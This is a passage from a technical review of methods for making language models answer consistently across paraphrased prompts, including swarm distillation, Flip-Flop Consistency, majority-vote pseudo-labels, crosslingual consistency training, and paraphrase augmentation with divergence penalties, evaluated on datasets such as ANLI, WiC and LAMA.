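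Kappa and accuracy moved in opposite directions on five of the 11 datasets, although two of the accuracy changes were small. On both ANLI datasets in the table, accuracy rose while agreement between templates fell. On WSC, a set of pronoun questions, kappa nearly doubled while accuracy fell by 11 points, or about 11 of the 104 questions. Zhou and colleagues blame the stopping rule, because a version from the middle of training did better than the original model. Only someone with the right answers could have known to choose that version. Researchers can use kappa to detect a model that gives every question the same label, but not one whose templates agree on wrong answers that vary from question to question.

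In the two datasets where Zhou and colleagues varied the number of training questions, ten were enough for swarm distillation to produce a large gain. Ten questions can't teach a model much about the world, so the training probably changed how T0 interpreted the task.

### Lower scores on chat models

In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) tried swarm distillation on three Llama-2 chat models. They trained the models on 10,000 general prompts with paraphrases, then tested them on everyday requests, each in its original wording and ten others. GPT-4 Turbo compared every reply with one of its own, and the score is the estimated chance that the Llama-2 reply was better.

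| Llama-2 chat model | Average over all wordings | Original wording | Worst wording | Standard deviation between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 19.5 → 19.3 | 25.6 → 18.3 | 5.4 → 3.9 | 13.3 → 12.7 |
| 13 billion | 24.0 → 22.1 | 27.5 → 25.9 | 4.8 → 6.0 | 16.3 → 14.3 |
| 70 billion | 29.2 → 26.4 | 32.2 → 29.3 | 9.4 → 8.0 | 15.6 → 14.8 |

Scores varied less between wordings after training, partly because scores for the best wordings fell by 3 to 5 points. The average also fell, though only slightly for the smallest model. "Consistency" here means that replies were of similar quality, not that they gave the same answer.

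The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Cao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | T0 | Llama-2 chat |
| Answer | One of two to four options | Free text |
| What changes between wordings | The template around a question | The whole request |
| Training questions | Mostly from the dataset used for testing | From a separate collection |
| Score | Accuracy | GPT-4 Turbo's preference |
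| Stopping rule | Fleiss' kappa | Variation in the log-probability of a reply between wordings |

No one seems to have varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which caused the different results. Cao and colleagues suggest that the models overfitted to their own replies, which may be worse than the text they originally learned from. That is plausible for free text, since the model has to imitate a whole reply, including its flaws, not just a label.

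They also tried voting, which involves no training. At each token, the model averages its probabilities over all paraphrases of the request. Swarm distillation pulls predictions towards the same kind of average. Voting raised the average score by 2.8 points for the smallest model and 2.2 for the largest, but lowered it by 6.7 for the middle one. For two of the three models, the averaged prediction was therefore a reasonable target, and the training itself probably caused the damage. A self-distillation control like Zhou and colleagues' would have helped show whether pulling together the predictions for different wordings was responsible.

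### Flip-Flop Consistency, step by step

Hejabi and colleagues thought that swarm distillation failed because it averages over all wordings, including those that the model handles badly. Flip-Flop Consistency instead uses the majority answer as a pseudo-label and pulls predictions towards the wordings that are most confident of it. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. The model answers under every template. If more than half of the answers match, that answer becomes the pseudo-label. Otherwise, training skips the question.
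2. The main loss term, consensus cross-entropy, raises the probability of the pseudo-label under all templates. This is ordinary training on a label, except that the label may be wrong.
3. The method ranks the templates that chose the pseudo-label by their margin, the difference in log-probability between that answer and the next best. The top few form the confident group $T$. All other templates go into a second group, $S$, even if they also chose the pseudo-label.
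4. A KL term pulls each prediction $q_s$ in the second group towards the confident group's average, $\bar q_T$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{flip}} = w\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{KL}(q_s \,\|\, \bar q_T)$$

5. A Jensen–Shannon term draws the confident predictions closer to one another.

The weight $w$ grows with the gap between the two groups' log-probabilities for the pseudo-label. If all templates agree and the median margin is high enough, every template counts as confident and step 4 doesn't apply.

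Suppose a model is asked which network first aired Homeland, in five different wordings. It answers Showtime to three of them, with margins of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1, and HBO to the other two. Showtime becomes the pseudo-label. If the confident group is limited to two wordings, it contains those with margins of 2.0 and 1.2, and the KL term pulls the model's predictions on the other three towards its predictions on these two. If the model answers Showtime twice, HBO twice and NBC once, training skips the question. But if it answers HBO three times, the same steps train it to answer HBO, which is wrong.

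Requiring a strict majority may matter little for agreement. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) describes similar training across languages, normally towards the most common answer even when it falls short of a majority. Adding the strict-majority requirement changed a kappa-type agreement score by no more than 0.011 in five of six comparisons and lowered it by 0.081 in the other.

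### How little the divergence terms add

Hejabi and colleagues used the same 11 datasets as Zhou and colleagues, but with a newer generative model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They measured correctness with F1, which combines how often the model is right when it gives a label and what share of that label's true cases it finds. A model that gets half its answers right can still have an F1 close to zero if it hardly ever gives the label F1 is computed for. The table shows average changes in percentage points.

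| Method | Agreement between templates | Mean F1 | Standard deviation of F1 between templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Flop Consistency | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |
| Pseudo-labels alone | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |

Training on the pseudo-labels alone produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding the KL and Jensen–Shannon terms raised F1 by 0.58 points and slightly lowered agreement, even though those terms directly target it. HellaSwag accounts for about 40% of the F1 gain. Hejabi and colleagues do not report how much results vary between repeated runs, so a difference this small could be chance. Elazar and colleagues' KL penalty had added similarly little to BERT's accuracy.

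One reason may be that the divergence terms often had little weight. On ANLI R1, the weight of the KL term was at most 0.015, compared with 1 for the pseudo-label term. On WSC, the KL weight went up to 0.6, but F1 was still only 0.25 points higher than with pseudo-labels alone.

The method's training loss uses no labels, but Hejabi and colleagues did use them to choose which checkpoint of each model to keep, based on its F1 on validation questions. Someone without labeled questions would need another stopping rule, and the WSC result for T0 shows how that can go wrong.

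With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the full method raised agreement by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98. There was no run with pseudo-labels alone for this model.

### When the majority labels are poor

Before training, Hejabi and colleagues also checked how good the majority labels were. A strict majority existed for 93.9% of the validation questions, and those labels had an average F1 of 59.5. F1 varied widely around that average, as this table for Qwen shows. The labels come from the validation questions, while the last two columns are for separate test questions.

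| Dataset | Questions with a majority | F1 of majority labels | Agreement | F1 of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 97.0% | 92.8 | 81.5 → 90.7 | 81.7 → 90.8 |
| StoryCloze | 100% | 89.2 | 85.2 → 97.3 | 85.4 → 96.3 |
| ANLI R1 | 93.0% | 66.9 | 52.3 → 78.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 |
| HellaSwag | 67.7% | 37.8 | 50.9 → 77.0 | 35.4 → 70.3 |
| WSC | 91.6% | 38.7 | 74.3 → 75.2 | 42.4 → 41.7 |
| CB | 78.6% | 35.8 | 46.7 → 50.3 | 31.7 → 31.8 |
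| WiC | 99.6% | 1.2 | 85.0 → 87.0 | 11.5 → 10.0 |

On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose and F1 fell. The model had a strict majority for almost every question, so the rule that skips questions without one skipped almost none. The majority answers' F1 of 1.2 most likely means that they were almost always "no", in which case about half of them would still be right. Training on such labels pushes a model further towards collapse. Llama showed the same pattern on WiC, where agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1% and F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

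Swarm distillation had the highest F1 of all the methods on WSC, CB and WiC, the three datasets where the majority labels were least useful. When the majority is often wrong, an average that keeps some weight on the minority's answer may do less harm. But the test sets for CB and WSC contain only 56 and 95 questions, so this is weak evidence.

The gain on HellaSwag, which asks the model to choose the most sensible ending for a passage, is harder to explain. F1 almost doubled even though the majority labels were poor, and the trained model did far better than those labels. Perhaps the labels, though noisy, were good enough to teach the model what kind of answer the templates required, and it could then use an ability it already had. HellaSwag and ANLI R1 together account for 55% of the total F1 gain over the 11 datasets.

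Similar failures occur in mathematics. *TTRL* (2025) introduced sampling many answers to a prompt and rewarding the model for giving the most frequent one. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small model trained this way learned to solve some new problems but failed on others that its majority answer had gotten right before training. The paper attributes those failures to repeated training on wrong majority answers.

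### New datasets, new wordings and internal representations

If the pseudo-labels only taught Qwen the answers to particular questions, the improvement would not carry over to other tasks. Hejabi and colleagues trained it on one dataset at a time and tested it on the other ten. They left out CB, WSC and WiC as training sets because of their poor results, which left 80 pairs of training and test datasets. F1 rose in 74 pairs and agreement in 64, with average gains of 7.6 and 7.5 points. Training on COPA, which has only 300 training questions, raised F1 on the other datasets by 11.8 points on average.

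The F1 gain on new datasets was thus almost as large as the 8.9 points on the dataset used for training. This suggests that the model mainly became better at following the prompts, as does the finding that ten training questions were enough for T0. That could help with a factual question if the model misreads some wordings, but not if it retrieves the wrong fact.

Gains also extended to new templates. On RTE and the three ANLI datasets, Hejabi and colleagues trained on some templates and tested on five others. F1 and agreement generally rose as the number of training templates grew, though they dipped slightly for ANLI R3 at ten templates.

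They then compared the representations in Qwen's last layer just before it answered. After training, different wordings of the same question had more similar representations on 10 of the 11 datasets, with average cosine similarity (which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way) rising by 0.04. Collapse could have the same effect, so they also measured the distance between questions with different correct labels. On RTE this distance grew from 0.028 to 0.032, while questions with the same label moved closer together. The ANLI datasets showed the same pattern, with smaller changes in the distance between labels.

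That is some evidence against collapse on these four datasets, but each has only two or three labels, while a model that recalls facts has to distinguish thousands of answers. Gains in the similarity of representations also did not track gains in the agreement of answers. On ANLI R3, similarity rose by only 0.003 while agreement rose by 16 points, and on WinoGrande, similarity rose by 0.17 while agreement rose by 8 points. Elazar and colleagues had likewise found little connection in BERT between similar representations and consistent answers.

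### The closest tests on factual questions

No one seems to have published a test of swarm distillation or Flip-Flop Consistency on paraphrased factual questions asked without supporting documents. Three related experiments did test models' stored knowledge, two using repeated answers to the same prompt and one using translations.

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied *TTRL*'s majority reward to six sets of factual questions, some of which require combining several facts, without giving the models access to a search engine. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 58.6% after training with the majority reward and 43.8% after training with correct answers on other questions. An 8-billion-parameter model scored between 43.0% and 49.2% with the majority reward, depending on the variant, and 48.0% with correct answers. The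 comparison is not quite fair, because the majority-reward models were trained on the test questions themselves, though without their answers.

The large gain for the smaller model is also surprising. Fan and colleagues found that taking the majority of many answers improved accuracy only marginally, so learning to give the majority answer should not help much either. Training with the majority reward collapsed more often than training with correct answers.

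*Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection* (2024) had mixed results with a similar idea. The model answered each question several times without being given a document, and training favoured the response that contradicted the others least. This helped models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but a Llama model with 13 billion lost more comparisons than it won.

The experiment most like paraphrase training used different languages instead of different wordings. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested CALM on multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. CALM trains a model towards its majority answer across languages. The changes below are in percentage points, and the consistency score compares how the model ranks the possible answers in each language.

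| Model | Consistency | Accuracy in English | Accuracy in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | +4.2 | 0.0 | +4.1 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | +3.0 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | +0.3 | −2.1 | −1.1 |
| Aya Expanse, 8 billion | +1.4 | −2.2 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | +3.0 | −2.2 | −5.0 |

Consistency rose for all five models, but accuracy improved for only one. Liu and colleagues suggest that languages in which a model performs badly can make the majority answer wrong.

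Their own method, direct consistency optimisation (DCO), also trains without correct answers but doesn't count votes. For two equally weighted languages, it multiplies the original model's probabilities for each answer in the two languages, then rescales the products to add up to 1 and uses them as the target. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% in English, and 30%, 40% and 30% in Swahili. A vote would be tied, but DCO's target gives the first answer 89%, because the nearly even Swahili probabilities hardly affect the result. This works well if a model is less certain when it is wrong, which was true of Qwen2.5 on these questions.

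DCO raised consistency and accuracy for all five models on the multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues also tested its effect on factual recall with BMLAMA, a multilingual relative of LAMA that pairs sentences such as "The capital of Italy is" with a list of candidate answers. When the same five models were trained on English paired with one other language at a time, accuracy rose by 12 to 18 points in the other languages and by 1 to 8 points in English.

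This is the best evidence so far that a model can recover facts by becoming consistent with itself. But the models started out much more accurate in English (58–68%) than in the other languages (36–39%), so the other languages could learn from the more accurate English answers. Two English wordings of a question rarely differ that much in accuracy, so the smaller gain in English is probably a better guide to what paraphrases could achieve. Liu and colleagues suggest using DCO on paraphrases but did not test it.

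## Whether the penalty adds anything to training on paraphrases with the right answer

When the right answers are available, paraphrase augmentation is a simpler way to make a model consistent. It is ordinary training on several wordings of each question, with the right answer attached to every wording and no consistency penalty. It is the fair baseline for a consistency penalty because a model that answers every wording correctly is also consistent. Results are mixed in the few experiments that compare the two, and the penalty produced only small gains in those on factual recall.

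### What the right answers already do

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. Suppose training has raised that probability to at least $1-\varepsilon$ under two wordings of a question. The two predictions then differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of their probability, which limits their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

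$$\mathrm{JS}(P, Q) \le \varepsilon \ln 2$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the divergence is at most 0.07, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for any two distributions. So once a model has learned the right answer under both wordings, there is almost no divergence left for the penalty to reduce. The penalty could still affect earlier training, or how the model handles facts and wordings outside the training data.

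Early in training, the penalty can slow learning of the right answer under a wording the model already gets right. In the Homeland example, the model gave Showtime 60% and HBO 30% under "originally aired on", but 20% and 70% under "premiered on". With cross-entropy alone, the slopes of the loss with respect to Showtime's score are −0.40 and −0.80, so gradient descent raises the score under both wordings. Adding a Jensen–Shannon term with a weight of 1 changes the slopes to about −0.31 and −0.88, so the score rises more slowly under "originally aired on", which the model had right, and faster under "premiered on", which it had wrong. The formulas don't show whether this helps overall with facts outside the training data.

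### Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning

*Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models* (Qiang, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) combined the two approaches for voice assistants. The model reads a request such as "wake me up at five am this week" and writes out the intent (set an alarm) and the details (the time and the date). The request contains everything the model needs, so the task does not test factual recall.

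Each training example consists of an original request, a reworded copy and the correct output $y$. If $\hat y_c$ and $\hat y_p$ are the model's predictions for the original and the copy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat y_c, y) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}(\hat y_p, y) + \lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{JS}}$$

where CE is cross-entropy. Without the last term, this is paraphrase augmentation.

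The output has many tokens, so there are many predictions to compare. When the two requests have the same length, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence over all positions in the output. Paraphrases often differ in length, which makes it hard to match up positions. For these, Qiang and colleagues average the predicted distributions over each output and compare the two averages:

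$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{JS}} = \mathrm{JS}(\bar y_c, \bar y_p)$$

This is a weaker requirement, because averaging discards token order. If the model puts all its probability on "A B" under one wording and on "B A" under the other, both averages give A and B 50% each. The penalty is then zero, although comparing position by position would give the maximum of $\ln 2$. The two versions are identical for one-token answers.

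The team fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants. They then reworded the test requests using paraphrases, synonyms, or words that sound alike, as in "give mi moore lite". Before any training on reworded requests, paraphrasing lowered the model's score by 8.6% for intents and 16.1% for details. The table shows how much each kind of training reduced the drop.

| Training | Reworded examples | Paraphrases: intent | Paraphrases: details | Average of all three: intent | Average of all three: details |
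|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, with right answers for the originals only | 3,000–6,000 | 9% | 6% | 9% | 15% |
| Right answers for both wordings | 3,000–6,000 | 31% | 45% | 46% | 49% |
| Right answers for both wordings, plus the penalty | 3,000–6,000 | 57% | 60% | 59% | 69% |
| Right answers for both wordings | about 50,000 | 57% | 74% | 58% | 59% |

The penalty helped little unless the model was also trained on the right answers for the paraphrases. When it was, adding the penalty removed another 26 points of the drop on paraphrases for intents and 15 points for details. Training on about eight times as many paraphrases without the penalty did equally well on intents and better on details. In this experiment, the penalty therefore mainly helped the model learn more from a small set of paraphrases.

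The measure may overstate the benefit of all of these methods, because it compares scores on reworded requests with scores on the originals and can improve when the model gets worse on the originals. Suppose a model scores 90% on the originals and 81% on the reworded requests, a relative drop of 10%. If training lowers the score on the originals to 85% and leaves the other at 81%, the drop shrinks to 4.7%, and more than half of it counts as recovered although the model handles no additional requests. The team also tuned the three weights carefully for each dataset, and the run without the penalty has one fewer weight to tune.

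### A comparison on tasks the models had not seen

In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, Sadrieh (2026) put the penalty through a harder test, in which a method did well only if its benefit carried over to new tasks and new templates. Sadrieh trained four Llama and Qwen models with the right answers on 48 datasets, each with several human-written templates, and tested them on 11 other datasets. Zhou and colleagues and Hejabi and colleagues had used the same 11 datasets for training without labels.

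The thesis extends the Jensen–Shannon penalty on averaged predictions to all pairs of templates for a question. It averages the penalty over pairs, whereas Elazar and colleagues sum theirs, so datasets with many templates do not get more weight.

The table compares four kinds of training. "Shuffled" is plain paraphrase augmentation, with questions and templates mixed at random. "Grouped" puts all templates of a question in the same batch, because the penalty compares them. The main figure is the average score over all test templates, where the score measures how many words the model's answer shares, in order, with the correct one. The figure in brackets is the variance of a question's score between templates, for questions the model gets right under at least one template. A question the model gets fully right under half of the templates and fully wrong under the rest would have a variance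 of 0.25.

| Model | First template only | Shuffled | Grouped | Grouped, with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 48.1 (0.149) | 52.2 (0.114) | 50.4 (0.119) | 52.1 (0.124) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 63.8 (0.036) | 65.8 (0.031) | 64.0 (0.034) | 65.5 (0.022) |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 52.1 (0.133) | 54.8 (0.124) | 54.7 (0.111) | 51.1 (0.143) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.5 (0.033) | 59.9 (0.033) | 56.1 (0.034) | 56.9 (0.036) |

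Shuffled augmentation had the highest average score on three of the four models. On the smaller Llama, the best method was another form of augmentation, which used one template per batch and worked through the templates in turn. It scored 54.0.

The penalty did best on the larger Llama, where it had the lowest variance of any method and the highest score on the worst template (56.3, against 52.3 for shuffled augmentation). Its average score there was slightly below shuffled augmentation's. On both Qwen models, the penalty did worse than training on the first template alone.

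Comparing the last two columns comes closest to isolating the penalty's effect, because both runs used the same batches. Adding the penalty raised the average score by between 0.8 and 1.7 points on three models and lowered it by 3.6 on the smaller Qwen. It also raised the variance, which it is meant to reduce, on every model except the larger Llama. The comparison is imperfect because Sadrieh chose the learning rate separately for each loss. On the smaller Qwen, the run with the penalty used a third of the learning rate of the run without it, which may explain part of its poor result.

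#### Agreement that did not carry over

To find out why the penalty did so poorly, Sadrieh measured how far the models' predictions for the first token of the answer diverged between templates. The table shows the average Jensen–Shannon divergence for grouped training without and with the penalty. For the training tasks, the measurement used new questions in templates from training.

| Model | Training tasks: without → with | New tasks: without → with |
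|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.026 → 0.024 | 0.081 → 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.025 → 0.021 | 0.058 → 0.062 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.030 → 0.036 | 0.080 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.063 → 0.056 | 0.070 → 0.069 |

On the training tasks, both Llama models had a lower divergence with the penalty than with any other method, but on new tasks their divergence was higher with the penalty than without it. They seem to have learned to answer consistently on particular tasks and templates, rather than to recognize when differently worded prompts mean the same thing. Hejabi and colleagues did find that agreement carried over to new datasets, but most of their improvement came from pseudo-labels, not from the divergence terms.

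Low divergence was also a poor predictor of stable answers on new tasks. Across the methods that used several templates, the correlation between divergence and the variance of scores averaged 0.71 on the training tasks but 0.13 on the new ones.

Sadrieh advises caution about the larger Qwen, which behaved differently from the other models in several ways. One possible reason is that its output layer was not trained, while the larger Llama's was.

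#### More wordings helped without a penalty

With shuffled training, using more templates per dataset raised the smaller Qwen's average score from 52.1 with one template to 53.2 with two, 53.8 with three and 54.8 with about five. Its variance fell from 0.133 to 0.124. The smaller Llama also improved overall, though it did worse with three templates than with two.

Choosing the best single template did not work as well as using several. Sadrieh used earlier scores to pick the best template for each dataset, but the smaller Llama then scored 44.9, below its 48.1 with the first template. One reason may be that different questions favoured different templates. As a result, the gap between the best and worst template was, on average, less than half as large for a whole dataset as for an individual question. Faghih and colleagues found a similar effect on factual questions, where gains and losses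 from rewording largely cancelled out.

#### When wordings pull in different directions

Grouped training without the penalty did worse than shuffled training on all four models, although the two used the same questions and templates. Sadrieh suggests this is because different wordings of a question produce conflicting gradients, which partly cancel when averaged over a batch. In the smaller Llama, at least two templates pushed in opposite directions on 57% of the parameters, and averaging reduced the size of the gradients by about a fifth. In the larger Llama, the figures were 63% and 17.5%.

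The 57% conflict rate is below what chance would produce. With five templates, about the average number here, gradients with random signs would conflict on $1 - 2 \times (1/2)^5$, or about 94%, of the parameters. The gradients also pointed in broadly similar directions overall, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54.

The conflict was strongest in the early layers, perhaps because their representations are closest to the prompt's wording. Sadanandan and Behzadan likewise found that adapters in early layers did more to make a medical model's answers consistent than adapters in later layers.

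Sadrieh developed two methods to resolve the conflict, based on techniques for merging separately trained models. The one called Prompt-TIES works as follows:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each template.
2. It sets the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient to zero.
3. For each parameter, it adds up the values across templates and keeps the sign of the total.
4. It averages only the values that have that sign.

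If a parameter's gradients from three templates are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.3, ordinary averaging gives 0.23, while Prompt-TIES drops the −0.3 and averages the other two to get 0.5. The other method, Prompt-DARE, zeroes a random 20% of the values rather than the smallest ones, and scales up the rest to compensate.

On the two small models, Prompt-TIES reduced the variance from 0.119 to 0.067 (Llama) and from 0.111 to 0.056 (Qwen) compared with ordinary grouped training, but average scores fell by about half a point. The variance fell less on the larger Llama and did not fall on the larger Qwen. Sadrieh trained the two larger models with LoRA adapters, whose parameters may not line up well enough between templates for this kind of merging.

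Like the consistency penalty, Prompt-TIES can make a model give the same wrong answer under every template. Sadrieh looked at the six commonsense questions on which the small Llama's answers varied most after shuffled training. With Prompt-TIES, the model gave the same answer under all seven templates for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

#### Limits of the comparison

Sadrieh's results are a reason for caution about this penalty, but they don't settle whether other consistency penalties help. Sadrieh tried four weights for the penalty in short runs on one model, then used the best one for all four models, none of which had more than 8 billion parameters. A weight that suits the small Llama may not suit the Qwen models. The significance tests resample the test questions, so they don't account for differences between repeated training runs. The runs with several templates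 also took more training steps than those with one, although Sadrieh saw no benefit from longer training in early tests.

For factual recall, the main limit is that none of the 11 test datasets measures it. Sadrieh dropped two sets of general-knowledge questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, from the pool of training data because the penalty requires templates that ask for exactly the same output, and no two templates in either set did.

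### Factual recall with the right answers

Two methods, P-Adapters (Newman and colleagues) and UniArk (Yang and colleagues), give more direct evidence. Both train on one set of facts and test on other LAMA facts from the same relations, with wordings unseen in training. In their main versions, neither has a loss term that compares predictions across paraphrases.

| | P-Adapters | UniArk |
|---|---|---|
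| Model | BERT-base | BERT-large |
| What training changes | A small network between BERT's input and its first attention layer | Small adapters inside BERT's layers |
| Wordings in training | About 40 per relation | One per relation |
| Score on unseen wordings | Accuracy: 15.7% → 41.5% | F1 on ParaRel: 16.0 → 28.5 |
| Consistency on unseen wordings | 13.3% → 61.3% | 46.6% → 71.3% |
| Further gain in consistency from an explicit consistency term | 5% on average | About half a point on ParaRel |

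The two columns are not comparable, because their models, wordings and scores differ. But in both, most of the gain came without a consistency penalty.

#### P-Adapters: turning many wordings into one prompt

BERT-base completes "The capital of Canada is" correctly with Ottawa, but completes "Canada, which has the capital city" with Winnipeg. To make both wordings work, P-Adapter training maximises the probability of the right answer $y$ given the adapted prompt:

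$$\max_f \; \log P_{\mathrm{BERT}}\big(y \mid f(e(p))\big)$$

where $e(p)$ is BERT's numerical representation of the prompt and $f$ is the adapter. Different wordings of a fact share the same $y$, so the adapter learns to make all of them lead to the same answer. This is paraphrase augmentation applied to a small add-on network.

Newman and colleagues compared several adapter designs. One replaces the whole representation of the prompt, and another leaves it intact and puts nine extra vectors in front of it. They concluded that keeping some of the original representation available to BERT is important, especially the subject's. This makes sense, since BERT can't recall the capital of Canada if the adapter has distorted the representation of "Canada".

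They also tried using a classifier to identify which relation a prompt is about, then replacing the wording with a single learned prompt for that relation. If the classifier always chose correctly, every wording of a fact would become the same input, and consistency would be 100% without any penalty. These designs usually did slightly better than the adapters, but they need training data labelled by relation, and someone has to mark the subject in every question. That works for a fixed list of relations, but not when users can ask about anything.

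#### UniArk: one wording and two additions

UniArk trains adapters on LAMA's single wording for each relation, together with the right answers. It then adds two things. The first is a loss term that discourages guessing. Its purpose is to spread the probability evenly over the top candidates when the prompt has no subject. (As printed, the formula does this only if its weight is negative.)

The other addition is a pair of prefixes, "It is true that" and "It is false that". The model receives each prompt in its original form and with each prefix. The final prediction is a weighted combination of the three resulting predictions, with opposite weights for "true" and "false", and training raises the probability of the right answer in it.

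The table shows what each part contributed for BERT-large. ParaTrex is Yang and colleagues' own set of paraphrases, which are more varied than ParaRel's.

| Training | F1, ParaTrex | F1, ParaRel | Consistency, ParaTrex | Consistency, ParaRel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters with right answers | 24.7 | 27.3 | 53.4% | 65.2% |
| With the term against guessing | 25.3 | 27.3 | 56.0% | 66.3% |
| With the prefixes | 26.9 | 28.4 | 60.8% | 70.5% |
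| With both (UniArk) | 28.0 | 28.5 | 62.9% | 71.3% |

(The consistency figures in the first row come from the paper's main results. Its ablation table gives figures that match RoBERTa's instead.)

On ParaRel, ordinary training on right answers in a single wording accounts for about nine tenths of the gain in F1 and three quarters of the gain in consistency. So a model can become much more consistent without seeing any paraphrases. The prefixes account for most of the remaining gains. They are a simple form of augmentation that gives the model two more versions of each prompt. Some of their benefit may come from combining three predictions at test time.

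Only part of the gain is better recall. On questions about official languages, the plain adapters answered "It" in 7.4% of cases, and UniArk reduced this to 1.2%. Replacing the pronoun with a language makes an answer more plausible and may make it correct, but it mainly shows that the model has learned what kind of word the blank needs.

The loss term against guessing largely stops the model from relying on common answers when a prompt has no subject. The plain adapters answered 12.8% of such prompts correctly, compared with 0.04% for UniArk. But the model may have learned to treat a missing subject as a special case, so common answers could still influence it when the subject is present.

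Fine-tuning all of BERT-large's parameters on the right answers, with neither addition, did slightly better than UniArk on unseen wordings. Its F1 was 28.5 on ParaTrex and 29.3 on ParaRel. Yang and colleagues do not report the fine-tuned model's consistency.

#### Adding the KL divergence

Yang and colleagues then followed Elazar and colleagues in adding a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the LAMA wording and for one, two or five paraphrases. Consistency on ParaRel rose from 71.3% to between 71.8% and 71.9%, regardless of the number of paraphrases, and F1 improved by a similarly small amount.

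This is the most direct test of adding a divergence term to training on right answers for factual recall. The result agrees with the 2021 ablation, in which the penalty raised accuracy by half a point. However, UniArk was already fairly robust to rewording, so the penalty may have had less to improve. Adding it to the plain adapters would have been a fairer test. Training on the same paraphrases with right answers but no divergence term would also have been fairer, because the experiment does not show whether the paraphrases or the penalty produced the small gain.

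Basu (2026), in *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It*, tested adding a consistency term to the training of a classifier that sorts requests by intent. On one dataset, accuracy stayed about the same (91.6% without the term and 90.9% with it). On another, the term lowered consistency from 66.5% to 58.8%. The classifier's usual training already drew examples of the same intent together, and the reworded examples were poor substitutes for real paraphrases because they were made by swapping, deleting and repeating words.

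### Rewording the question or rewording the fact

So far, "training on paraphrases" has meant rewording the question, which the model answers by retrieving something it may already have stored. A developer can also reword the text from which the model learns the fact, and this can change how the model stores it.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with biographies of invented people. They trained small language models from scratch, so the models could have learned the facts only from the biographies. They then trained the models to answer questions about some of the people and tested them on the others.

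Models trained on only one biography per person could reproduce the text but mostly failed to answer questions about the people in the test group, even when trained on more questions. Models trained on several biographies per person, with different wording and sentence order, could answer most of the questions.

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that after training on varied biographies, a model's internal representation of a person's name already contained information such as the person's birthplace. After training on only one biography per person, that information often became available only once the model had read the preceding text in the biography. A question that starts with the name does not supply that text, so the model can't retrieve the answer. Training on varied biographies of some people also made it easier to extract facts about people who had only one.

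This limits what a consistency penalty on questions can do. If a model has stored a fact in a form it can't retrieve from any question, it will fail under every wording. Its wrong answers may still agree, and then the penalty is zero. Training on paraphrases of the question with the right answer can teach the model that fact, but only because the training data now states it again. For other facts stored in the same way, rewording the original training text should help more.

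The distinction may matter most for rare facts. A large collection of text probably states a well-known fact in many ways, but may mention an obscure one only once or twice. If having so few mentions causes a problem with how the model stores a fact, that would fit Calderon and colleagues' finding that Gemini 3 Pro recalled fewer of its stored facts when they were rare, although the finding does not prove that storage is the cause.

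With fill-in-the-blank prompts, rewording a question and rewording a statement of fact can look the same. "Homeland premiered on [MASK]" is a question, but training on it with Showtime as the target also teaches the model a statement of fact. Elazar and colleagues probably reworded both at once in their masked-word training, but only for relations that were not in the test.

P-Adapters and UniArk also trained and tested on different facts, so their gains must come mainly from better retrieval of facts BERT had already stored, or from better guesses. To test whether a penalty adds anything when a model learns new facts, researchers would need to vary the wording of the statements and the questions separately, and run each combination with and without the penalty.

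## Consistency training for factual questions answered in free text

Most of the penalties described so far compare probabilities over a short list of possible answers, which people rarely supply when they ask a factual question. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to train for consistency, and these usually make a model's answers agree more often across paraphrases. There is little evidence that models also become more accurate when the training doesn't use correct answers. When it does, the clearest gain on questions asked without documents is in how many facts a model gets right under every wording.

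### Why the KL penalty does not suit free text

Suppose a model always answers correctly that Showtime first aired Homeland. Under one wording of the question, it starts its reply with "Showtime" 90% of the time and with "It", as in "It first aired on Showtime", 10% of the time. Under another wording, these percentages are reversed. The answer is the same under both wordings, but the two-way KL penalty on the first token is about 3.5, more than four times the 0.78 in the earlier example, where the model's top answers were two different networks.

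The penalty can also be too small when it is averaged over all positions. "It first aired on Showtime" and "It first aired on HBO" give different answers but differ in only one word out of five, so the four matching words dilute the penalty.

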